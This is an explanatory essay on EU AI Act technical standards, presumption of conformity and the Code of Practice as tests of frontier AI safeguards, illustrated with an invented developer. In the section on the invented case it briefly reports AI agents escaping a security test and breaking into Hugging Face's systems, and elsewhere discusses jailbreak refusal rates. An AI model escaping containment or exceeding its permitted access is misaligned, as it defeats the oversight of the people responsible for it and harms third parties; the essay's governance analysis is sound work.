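# Technical standards and presumption of conformity as tests of whether AI safeguards are adequate

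## What an outside standard for AI safeguards has to measure

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models of their day. Their developers test each new one for abilities that could cause mass harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model has such an ability, its developer should strengthen its safeguards. Safeguards include protecting the model's weights from theft, blocking dangerous requests from users, and keeping the model from acting outside the computer systems it has permission to use. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's own rules call for stronger safeguards.

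For the most part, the developer decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The alternative is an outside standard, which here means any written requirement or graded benchmark that someone other than the developer has set and that a reader can compare the safeguards against. Examples include the technical standards that European standards bodies write in support of EU law, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and the five security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, uses to grade the protection of model weights. Outside standards are attractive largely because an official without a laboratory can check a developer's files against them. But the official needs to know whether the safeguards are adequate, meaning that they reduce the risk from the crossed threshold to an acceptable level, and a developer can fully meet a standard with safeguards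 that don't.

### How developers judge their own safeguards

Anthropic published the first corporate framework of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compares the twelve frameworks. Nine have capability thresholds, eleven include commitments to secure model weights, and all twelve include some measure against misuse of a released model.

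To set a threshold, a developer starts from a threat model, meaning a plausible path from the AI to a catastrophe, and writes down the ability that path depends on. The resulting thresholds are similar across companies but differ in detail. OpenAI's lower biological threshold is "meaningful" help to a novice in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Anthropic's, in the version that METR quoted, was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to both make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model that could teach a novice to make a known pathogen, but not to spread it, would cross OpenAI's threshold but arguably not Anthropic's. Each company also decides for itself what terms like "meaningful" and "severe" mean.

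OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most useful document for following the judgement from start to finish. A model reaches the framework's High threshold if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and its Critical threshold if it could open an unprecedented one. Before release, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold, considering all the evidence and not only the test scores. If it has, staff list the ways the harm could happen, match safeguards to each, and choose a method and a pass mark for measuring how well each safeguard performs. They record this in a Safeguards Report. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes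 the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI declared its own safeguards sufficient for release.

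Outsiders have a role in these procedures, but the developer largely decides how large it is. OpenAI's framework provides for third parties to stress-test safeguards if the company thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a company oversight body, the power to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Developers can also change their own standards. Two weeks before the Astra designation, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 in METR's December 2025 comparison and had reached version 3.4 by July, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). There may be good reasons for each revision, but the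 company that wants to release the model has still written the threshold, chosen the tests and decided what counts as enough.

### Three questions that sound like one

Asking whether AI safeguards are good enough combines three questions: whether the developer followed the standard, whether the safeguards work, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

An auditor can usually determine from records and interviews whether a developer followed the standard. If the standard requires encrypted weights and a yearly intrusion test, the auditor checks the encryption settings and the test report. These checks don't establish whether a competent thief could still steal the weights, but it is tempting to stop there because they give a yes-or-no answer.

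Somebody has to attack a safeguard to find out whether it works. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which are prompts built to get round a model's refusals, while its earlier model GPT‑5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI was testing its own model, and it measured only one layer of protection. It also used one collection of attacks, and a cleverer attacker would produce a different refusal rate.

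Even if everyone trusts the measured failure rate of a safeguard, they still have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests and, generously, that each attempt is independent of the last. Someone who tries 20 times then has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of getting at least one answer. Whether 18% is tolerable depends on how many people try, how much one answer helps them, how soon the company notices and bans them, and how many people could die. Most people would accept that risk for a request about picking locks, but not for one about a pandemic pathogen.

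OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats the effectiveness of the safeguards and the residual risk as separate entries in a Safeguards Report, but it has no rule for getting from one to the other. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. The objection is fair, and a second OpenAI document strengthens it. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, the relevant risks include a contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Yet the capability threshold for novices and biological weapons is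 almost word for word the same in both. One test result therefore informs two decisions about acceptable risk in which the harm at stake differs by a factor of roughly a hundred.

Safeguards can also become acceptable without changing. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. One can defend this policy as realistic or criticize it as a race to the bottom that these conditions only slow, but testing the safeguards would not show which view is right.

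### Process, performance and design standards

Which of the three questions a standard helps with depends largely on what kind of standard it is.

A process standard prescribes how an organisation works. Restaurant hygiene rules, for example, require staff to log the fridge temperature every day and have a written plan for when it is too warm. Customers can still fall ill even if the inspector finds the log in order, though a kitchen that keeps its log honestly is probably safer than one that keeps none. A performance standard prescribes a result that someone must measure. For example, a laboratory drops a cycle helmet with a dummy head inside it, and the shock to the head must stay below a limit, but the manufacturer can choose what the helmet is made from. A design standard prescribes the thing itself, such as the shape and spacing of the pins on an electric plug. Anyone with a ruler can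 check it, but a better plug of another shape fails.

All three kinds of standard appear in AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is a process standard. So is ISO 27001, the information security standard with which OpenAI aligns its security programme. A rule that two people must approve every access to the weights is a design standard. A requirement that the protection hold against an attacker of a stated skill and budget would be a performance standard, provided that someone tests it.

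The label on a standard is a poor guide to what the standard measures. In its request for standards under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the European Commission described such standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based". The ten topics listed in its *General FAQ* are more mixed. Accuracy and robustness are suited to measurement, while quality management, record-keeping and risk management mostly concern how a provider runs its business. An official should check that a standard includes a test and a pass mark before relying on it as evidence that a safeguard works.

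Setting a pass mark for a safety standard requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The committee that wrote the helmet standard had to decide how hard a blow the wearer's head may take, and it could consult a long record of injuries. Nobody has a comparable record of biological attacks carried out with AI, so whoever sets a pass mark for blocking misuse will be making a choice about public safety with little evidence, even though it will appear in the standard as a technical requirement.

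### Why lawmakers hand over the detail

European lawmakers nonetheless chose to rely on such documents. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces the AI Act's method to EU product safety law and contrasts it with the approach of the EU's data protection and platform laws. According to the JRC, the Commission's research service, the law states essential requirements and technical standards define concrete ways of meeting them. Harmonised standards are those that the European standards bodies write for this purpose at the Commission's request.

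The plainest reason for the arrangement is expertise, since few members of parliament could specify a test for the robustness they require of high-risk systems. *Standard Setting*, a page on the legal guide artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that the details can be revised. The Act refers to the state of the art without describing it, and technical experts are expected to fill in the details and update them as methods change. Amending the law itself is slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette of laws, in July 2024, by which time the models had changed a great deal. A single European standard also spares a company from meeting a different national rule in each country, and the Commission's request cites free movement within the Union and equal conditions of competition, especially for smaller firms.

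When lawmakers leave the details to standards bodies, they give up much of their control over what the law means in practice. Commission officials attend the standards committee's meetings, review the finished text and can decline to endorse it, but they don't draft it. If "appropriate human oversight" becomes a particular checklist, the people who wrote the checklist have settled a question that voters might have cared about. Lawmakers also lose control of the timing. The standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing on the law's timetable. The EU cited the delay when it postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026. Companies may also choose not to use the finished standard, because following a harmonised standard is voluntary, although doing so can give them a legal advantage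 called the presumption of conformity.

### The AI Act's two tracks

The EU AI Act has two separate sets of obligations, and nearly all the European standards work so far falls under the set that does not cover safeguards on frontier models.

One track covers high-risk AI systems, which are classified by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples: software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides on credit, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. A person could unfairly lose a job or a loan, or a machine could injure a patient. The other track covers general-purpose AI models and depends on what the model can do. Its strictest category, general-purpose models with systemic risk, includes frontier models, and OpenAI places its own frontier models there.

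A general-purpose model with systemic risk can also be part of a high-risk system. If a recruitment firm builds a CV-sorting tool on such a model, the tool is a high-risk system, and the firm must show, among other things, that a human can oversee it. The model's developer must deal with the danger that someone uses the model to plan a biological attack. An official can learn almost nothing about that danger from good evidence about the recruitment tool.

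The Commission's request for a standard on "cybersecurity specifications for AI systems" concerns high-risk systems, although the title could be misread as covering the protection of frontier weights. Safeguards against biological misuse, theft of weights and loss of containment fall under general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not requested any standard for these models as of October 2026 and had pointed developers to the Code of Practice instead.

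### An invented case: Aldermoor

Aldermoor is an invented developer that sells access to a general-purpose model through a chat application and a programming interface. Some of its customers are in the EU, and it keeps the model's weights on its own servers. Its framework has a biological threshold much like OpenAI's, which a model crosses if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological weapon. Tests on a version without refusals show that Aldermoor's newest model has crossed this threshold. Aldermoor accepts the finding but still wants to release the model, and it offers three safeguards.

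The first is weight security. Aldermoor encrypts the weights, gives few employees access to them and requires two people to approve each access, because a thief could train the refusals away and run the model with no filter. Misuse blocking deals with people who come in as ordinary users. The model refuses dangerous requests, classifiers (smaller models that screen questions and answers) catch some of what the refusals miss, and staff close the accounts of persistent offenders. Containment limits the model's own actions. Aldermoor's model can write and run code, so during training and testing the company keeps it in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no open route to the internet.

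OpenAI's framework requires only security controls and misuse safeguards at the equivalent biological threshold. Aldermoor adds containment because filters on the public service can't reach a model that breaks out of its test environment. Such a breakout happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists containment, along with monitoring and alignment, among the safeguards the company needed to strengthen. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also gives sandboxing as the measure for the research stage.

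Aldermoor's file goes to the company officer who must sign the release, to an auditor, and to an official at the Commission. It contains an ISO 27001 certificate for weight security, a test of misuse blocking in which the filters stopped 99 of every 100 harmful requests, and a network diagram for containment. Aldermoor addresses the remaining risk in one sentence, stating that it considers the risk acceptable.

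## Finding out what legal weight a harmonised standard carries

A certificate of compliance with a technical standard is usually just evidence, which an official may find convincing or not. But for a small group of standards, EU product law requires the authorities to assume that a company that has followed the standard meets the matching legal requirement, until they can show that it doesn't. Aldermoor's file contains an ISO 27001 certificate, and before the Commission official spends a day on it, she should find out whether she is free to find it unconvincing. That depends on whether the Commission asked for the standard, whether it has cited the standard in the Official Journal, and which article of the AI Act the standard covers.

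### The bargain of 1985

Until the mid-1980s, the European Community tried to write technical details into its directives. The member states had to agree on them unanimously, and a directive on a single type of product could take ten years or more. In May 1985 the Council adopted a resolution on a "new approach", which put essential requirements in the law and left the details to voluntary standards, as is still done today. National authorities would have to presume that a product made to such a standard met the essential requirements, while a manufacturer that didn't follow the standard would have to prove that its product met them.

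The presumption makes a voluntary standard attractive because the manufacturer, in return for paying for the document and giving up some freedom of design, knows what an inspector will accept. The EU now runs this arrangement through Regulation 1025/2012, its general law on standardisation, and the AI Act adopts it with few changes.

### From the request to the Official Journal

The Commission begins with a standardisation request, which names the legal requirements that the standards should support and sets a deadline. According to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, it issued the request for the AI Act in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and amended it in January 2025. Standards bodies can decline a request, but the two that received this one, CEN and CENELEC, accepted it. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts.

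A finished draft goes to public enquiry. The national standards bodies collect comments in their own countries and vote on the draft, and partner organisations such as the European Trade Union Confederation can also comment. The committee then revises the text in response to the comments. Ordinarily, the national bodies then hold a formal vote to accept or reject the revised text, which they can no longer change. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that AI drafts could skip the formal vote after a favourable enquiry vote. This saves time, but the national bodies lose their vote on any changes the committee makes after the enquiry.

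CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard, and the national bodies sell it under their own prefixes. At this point it has no special force under the AI Act. The Commission still has to compare the text with the Act. If it is satisfied, it publishes the standard's title and number, but not the text, in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity begins with that citation.

People easily confuse a standard's publication with its citation, as happened with EN 18286, the first AI Act standard to complete both steps. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentioned that the Commission had yet to publish the reference. But on 23 July the British standards body launched its own edition with a press release, BSI's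 *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), which described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". That was not true until 14 October. The error probably did little harm, since the EU had already postponed the high-risk duties. In a live dispute, though, an auditor who relied on the press release would have credited a company with a legal advantage it did not have.

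The distinction between a draft and a cited standard may soon be less clear. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform that would let companies use some interim results of standards work to demonstrate conformity before the standard is finished (Prompt Media, *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani*, 2026). Parliament and the Council have to agree before the reform can take effect.

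### Reading Article 40

The amended text of the article appears in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. The first paragraph is one long sentence, and most of its phrases limit the presumption of conformity.

The presumption of conformity applies to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models that are "in conformity with" a harmonised standard. It therefore depends on actual conformity, and a certificate is only evidence of that conformity. A company can claim the presumption without a certificate, and can lose it while still holding a valid certificate.

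The standard's reference must also have appeared in the Official Journal. ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 do not meet this condition, however many companies use them, because the Commission has not cited them under the AI Act. The words "or parts thereof" allow a company to follow only some clauses of a cited standard, but the presumption then covers only those clauses.

The last limit, which matters most to anyone checking safeguards, is that the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". Article 15 of the Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to cope with errors and to resist attempts to manipulate them. Suppose a cited standard requires testing a CV-sorting tool with misspelt and incomplete applications, but not with applications in which a candidate has hidden instructions to the software. A tool that passes is presumed to meet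 the requirement on errors, but its provider must still prove in some other way that it resists manipulation.

An official can find the limits of the presumption of conformity without reading the whole standard. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that each cited standard will come with an annex matching the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses. If a requirement is missing from the annex, the provider has no good basis for claiming a presumption of conformity with it.

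Article 40 also obliges the Commission to request standards without undue delay for all the high-risk requirements, but only "as applicable" for general-purpose models. The article gives participants in standard-setting several aims, including promoting investment, innovation and the competitiveness of the European market. These aims are reasonable for an industrial standard, but because of them an official shouldn't assume the committee chose a pass mark on safety grounds alone.

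*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, did not change the first paragraph of Article 40. It added a duty to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. For high-risk AI systems, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) also extends the presumption of conformity created by cited AI standards to cover the safety requirements of the Machinery Regulation.

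### Who has to prove what

Without a cited standard, the provider of the CV-sorting tool has to make its own case that, for example, its event logs meet the Act, and the official can reply that she is not persuaded. If there is a cited standard on logging and the provider shows that it followed it, the official has to prove that the logs fall short of the law. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities.

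The official has two easier options to try before rebutting the presumption. She can check whether the provider followed the standard, because if the logs described in the manual don't exist on the servers, the presumption never arose. She can also argue that the standard doesn't cover the requirement in dispute. If both attempts fail, she has to rebut the presumption by showing that a system built to a relevant standard still breaks the law. This may take a few days' work with the provider's data if the dispute is about logs, but for robustness she may need a laboratory, access to the system, and staff who can design a better test than the standards committee did.

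The strength of the presumption therefore depends a good deal on the regulator's resources. Anyone with the evidence can legally rebut it, but if the regulator can't afford to run the tests, a provider is almost as safe as if the presumption were absolute. This would be a serious problem for frontier models, where properly testing a misuse filter requires skilled attackers and, for biological weapons, people who know which answers are dangerous.

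Article 82 gives market surveillance authorities one power that the presumption cannot block. If a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must require the operator to act. So the legislators did not treat compliance as proof that the remaining risk was acceptable, even for the systems that harmonised standards were designed for.

Applying harmonised standards can also determine whether anyone outside the company examines a product. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Under Regulation 2026/1744, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can still do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, covering every requirement in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those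 requirements range from risk management to cybersecurity. Applying EN 18286 alone is not enough, because it is a quality management standard.

### Objecting to the standard itself

If an official rebuts the presumption of conformity for one provider, every other provider that follows the same standard still benefits from it. Removing the presumption for all of them requires a formal objection to the standard under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012.

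Only a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. They can object before or after the Commission cites the standard, and must give the Commission a detailed explanation. The Commission then consults a committee of member states or sectoral experts. If it has not yet cited the standard, it can cite it, refuse to cite it, or cite it with a restriction, such as excluding a weak clause. If it has already cited the standard, it can keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. It can also ask the standards body to revise the standard.

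A researcher who discovers that a cited test is easy to cheat can't file a formal objection and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to file one. The regulation doesn't suspend the presumption of conformity while the Commission considers the objection. After citation, the Commission is also judging a complaint about a text it has already approved. A formal objection is a reasonable way to correct a defective clause about physical guard rails, where the defect will be the same next year, but it is poorly suited to a safeguard that attackers have just learned to defeat.

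### When a private text becomes part of EU law

Private committees write harmonised standards, so the Court of Justice has had to decide whether these texts count as law. It first considered the question in a dispute about gravel.

In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), decided in October 2016, the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard even though a private body had written it. The case began when the floors and ceilings cracked in a Dublin youth centre built on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt, and the builder sued the company. The parties disagreed about the harmonised standard for such stone, so the Irish Supreme Court referred the question to the Court of Justice. The Court reasoned that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law", because compliance with it triggers a presumption created by EU legislation. It also noted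 that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the standard's development, and that the standard has its legal effects only after the Commission has published the reference.

The same judgment limits what a company gains from the presumption. The Court held that the presumption did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the stone was of merchantable quality under ordinary sales law. By the same logic, a provider that can rely on the AI Act's presumption of conformity in a dispute with a regulator should not expect it to defeat a customer's claim for breach of contract.

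The second case concerned the right to read the standards. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell the documents and claim copyright in them. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal in March 2024 in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P). It reasoned that if a standard is part of EU law, people need access to it to know their rights and obligations. The Court did not settle whether copyright protects harmonised standards. In a decision that October, the European Commission (2024) acknowledged that these standards may now be open to access requests, since the Court had found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

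For an auditor, this means that a court, rather than the drafting committee or the certifier, has the final word on an ambiguous clause. It also means that the people a system affects, such as rejected job applicants, can ask to see the standard its provider relies on.

The judgments also make the Commission's review before citation more important than it looks. In *James Elliott*, the Court could treat a private text as part of EU law largely because the Commission controlled the process. If the Commission cited standards without examining them properly, a private committee would in practice be legislating. Openness during drafting is a separate issue, because a right to read the finished standard comes too late for anyone who wanted to change it. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission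 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286:2026 is a standard for quality management systems, the policies, procedures and records an organisation uses to keep its work up to a required level. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it contains requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining such a system, and is meant for providers of AI systems in any sector. Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system. This must include, among other things, a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for testing the AI system before and after release, rules for managing data, a plan for monitoring the product once customers have it, and a way of reporting serious incidents.

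BSI (2026) compared Article 17 with two international standards under which companies may already hold certificates: ISO 9001, the general quality standard, and ISO/IEC 42001. It found nothing in either about reporting serious incidents under the Act or communicating with the authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls on data, but organisations can choose which to apply, whereas Article 17 makes data management compulsory.

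EN 18286 is a process standard. A recruitment firm that follows it should have a written procedure for validating its CV-sorting tool and records showing that staff used the procedure, but the tool may still reject too many good applicants.

The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and the resulting presumption of conformity concerns Article 17, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. That scope is narrower than some descriptions suggest. CEN-CENELEC said the standard also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, which are covered by separate requirements in Articles 9 to 15. A provider may well use EN 18286 to organise its work on these matters, but it should not assume that the results are therefore presumed to meet those requirements.

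The legal basis for a presumption about Article 17 also has a gap. The first paragraph of Article 40 gives high-risk systems a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission's revised standardisation request likewise described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. On a strict reading, then, a standard about Article 17 cannot create a presumption. The best reply is that the subparagraph added in 2026 refers to a presumption of conformity with "Sections 2 and 3", which suggests that the legislators thought Article 40 already covered Section 3 or wanted it to. The Commission's decision to cite the standard also supports this broader reading. That is probably enough for daily practice, but a provider that relies on EN 18286 in court should be ready to answer the strict reading.

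None of this helps with a frontier model's safeguards. Those fall under Article 55, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and protect the model against theft and attack. EN 18286 supports a different article, which applies to providers of high-risk systems. The Act's definition of conformity assessment, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also refers only to the requirements for high-risk systems. A frontier developer can still follow the standard and obtain a certificate, but the certificate would create no presumption of conformity. It would be modest evidence that the company keeps records and knows who is responsible for what.

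### Common specifications as a fallback

Standards bodies can refuse a request or deliver a standard that the Commission won't cite. Article 41 then lets the Commission adopt its own technical requirements, called common specifications, after a vote by a committee of member states.

The Commission can do this only on two conditions. First, it must have requested a harmonised standard without success, meaning that no standards body accepted the request, or that the standards missed the deadline, did not comply with the request or dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a standard covering the requirement, and the Commission must not expect to publish one within a reasonable period.

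Under Article 41, whoever follows a common specification gets the same presumption, with the same "to the extent" limit. The European Commission calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards" in its FAQ, which is a fair contrast with codes of practice but overlooks common specifications.

Common specifications are harder to depart from than harmonised standards. A provider can ignore a harmonised standard and show that it meets the law, but a provider that departs from a common specification must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping parts of the specification.

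Regulation 2026/1744 did not change Article 41; its list of amendments skips from Article 40 to Article 42. But it did expand the role of common specifications. They can now help a manufacturer keep the option of assessing its own product, and they also count under the Machinery Regulation.

For some high-risk requirements, the missed deadlines arguably satisfy the first condition already, although the Commission can hardly claim that no standard is coming while JTC 21 is finishing several. For frontier models, the Commission has not requested a standard for safeguards, so no request can have failed. It therefore could not adopt a specification for blocking biological misuse under Article 41 today, even if it already had an excellent one.

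### The result for Aldermoor

Aldermoor's officer offers to add a certificate under EN 18286 to the file. The certificate would add nothing in law, because the file is about the model and Article 17 applies to providers of high-risk systems. If Aldermoor also sold a recruitment tool, it would be such a provider, and getting the certificate would be sensible. The recruitment firms that build on its model can use the standard for the same reason.

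The ISO 27001 certificate also creates no presumption of conformity, because the Commission did not request that standard to support the AI Act and has not cited it. The official may treat the certificate as evidence that Aldermoor manages information security systematically, and still ask whether anyone has tested that security by trying to steal the weights. No cited standard covers the misuse filter or the sandbox either. Aldermoor must therefore show with its own evidence that it meets the Act's duties on all three safeguards, and the official may disagree with any of that evidence.

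## Using the EU Code of Practice while no standard for frontier models exists

Aldermoor has to supply its own evidence, but it can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models to work out what that evidence should look like. The Code has a chapter on the safeguards of frontier models, and a developer may use the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act. If a developer has promised to follow the Code, an official knows what the developer's file should contain, but she still has to read the file and decide whether she agrees with it.

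### Three ways to comply with Article 55

Article 55(2) gives frontier developers three ways to show that they have met the duties in Article 55(1). They may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. Once one is published, complying with it gives them a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers. A developer that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

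Because the Commission has not requested a standard for frontier models, only the Code and the alternative means are available today. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that the Code might serve as a bridge until a harmonised standard arrives. Providers may rely on a code until a standard is "published", but the presumption begins only when the standard is cited, which was about three months later in the case of EN 18286. On a literal reading, a frontier developer could have neither the Code nor the presumption to rely on during such a gap. The sensible reading is that "published" means cited, but the Commission would do well to say so before the first such standard appears.

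Relying on the Code gives a provider less protection than a presumption of conformity would, because the burden of proof stays with the provider and an official can find the provider's evidence unconvincing. The Code's opening objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, confirmed that the Code was an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission and the Board did not find that any developer's safeguards were adequate, and a press release that implies they did is wrong.

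As enacted in 2024, Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models) and the AI Board to assess whether a code of practice covers the duties in the Act and to publish the result. It also lets the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, which gives the code "general validity" within the Union. The Act doesn't define that phrase, but it probably means that authorities everywhere in the EU must accept the code as a valid route to compliance, and probably not that companies must sign it. The August 2025 confirmation was an assessment of adequacy, and the Commission still describes the Code as voluntary. Regulation 2026/1744 has since amended the Act, so the wording of the approval power is best checked in the current consolidated text.

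### From risk tiers to a release decision

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. A signatory first writes a framework, much like the policies that frontier developers already publish. Before releasing a model, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

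Under the Code, a developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The developer must also look for other risks, but it can't skip these four even if it regards its product as a writing assistant.

For each of the four risks, the developer must define systemic risk tiers, which are the Code's version of capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. But the developer chooses where to set each tier, so two signatories could set their biological tiers as differently as OpenAI and Anthropic set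 their thresholds and both comply with the Code.

The developer also chooses how much risk is acceptable. It must explain how it will use the tiers to decide, and justify why that method keeps the risk acceptable. Under the Code's strict release rule, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model while it improves the safeguards. The rule makes no exception for cases where a rival has released a similar model, whereas OpenAI's framework does. However, the developer judges the risks against its own criterion, and its risk estimate need not be a number. The Code accepts a rating such as "moderate", or a pairing such as "unlikely" and "high impact".

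The developer must then add a safety margin to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, for tests that missed some of what the model could do, and for people getting round the safeguards. The developer sets the size of the margin, and this choice can decide the outcome. In the earlier example, a 99% filter gave a user making 20 attempts an 18% chance of success. A more cautious developer with the same test result might assume that real attackers will do better than its testers and that the filter will stop only 95% of attempts. The user's chance of success is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

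### The targets that the drafters dropped

The drafters tried to write numbers into the Code. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, proposed performance indicators with targets. For the highest risk tier, 80% of a developer's evaluations should be state of the art, and other researchers should have reproduced half of them. Engineering hours spent drawing out a model's dangerous abilities should equal 75% of those spent on the company's largest project outside safety. Exploratory safety research should take up 10% of all research hours.

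By March 2025, the third draft had no such indicators and warned readers not to expect any in the final text. The loss is smaller than it looks, because the indicators measured how hard and how well a developer tested, and none set a limit on acceptable risk. Some were also easy to meet on paper, since a company can raise its share of good evaluations by deleting the poor ones. Still, an auditor could have checked the indicators by counting.

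The final text relies on words such as "appropriate", "best practice" and "state of the art". Samwald and colleagues defined best practice as whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. On that definition, if every frontier developer accepted a mediocre filter, that filter would be best practice. The drafters partly guarded against this by defining the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. They added that signatories will often have to reach it. To hold a developer to the state of the art, an official needs to know the research at least as well as the developer does.

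### Testing the misuse safeguards

The Code requires safeguards against misuse to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes jailbreaks and extra training designed to remove a model's refusals. It lists example safeguards, such as filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. A developer may choose among these or use something else, and the Code sets no minimum refusal rate.

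The Code is more demanding about how a developer tests. The more a release decision depends on a particular safeguard, the more broadly and deeply the developer must test that safeguard, including by attacking it. Testers must also be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it in the developer's risk scenarios. But the developer writes those scenarios, and one about a lone novice who gives up after an afternoon requires a much weaker test than one about a patient group that shares successful jailbreaks. An official should therefore read the scenario before looking at the test score.

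Outside evaluators must normally assess the model as well. They must not depend on the developer financially or managerially, and they get access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. The developer selects the evaluators and explains its choice. If it searches early and finds nobody qualified, it may go ahead without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

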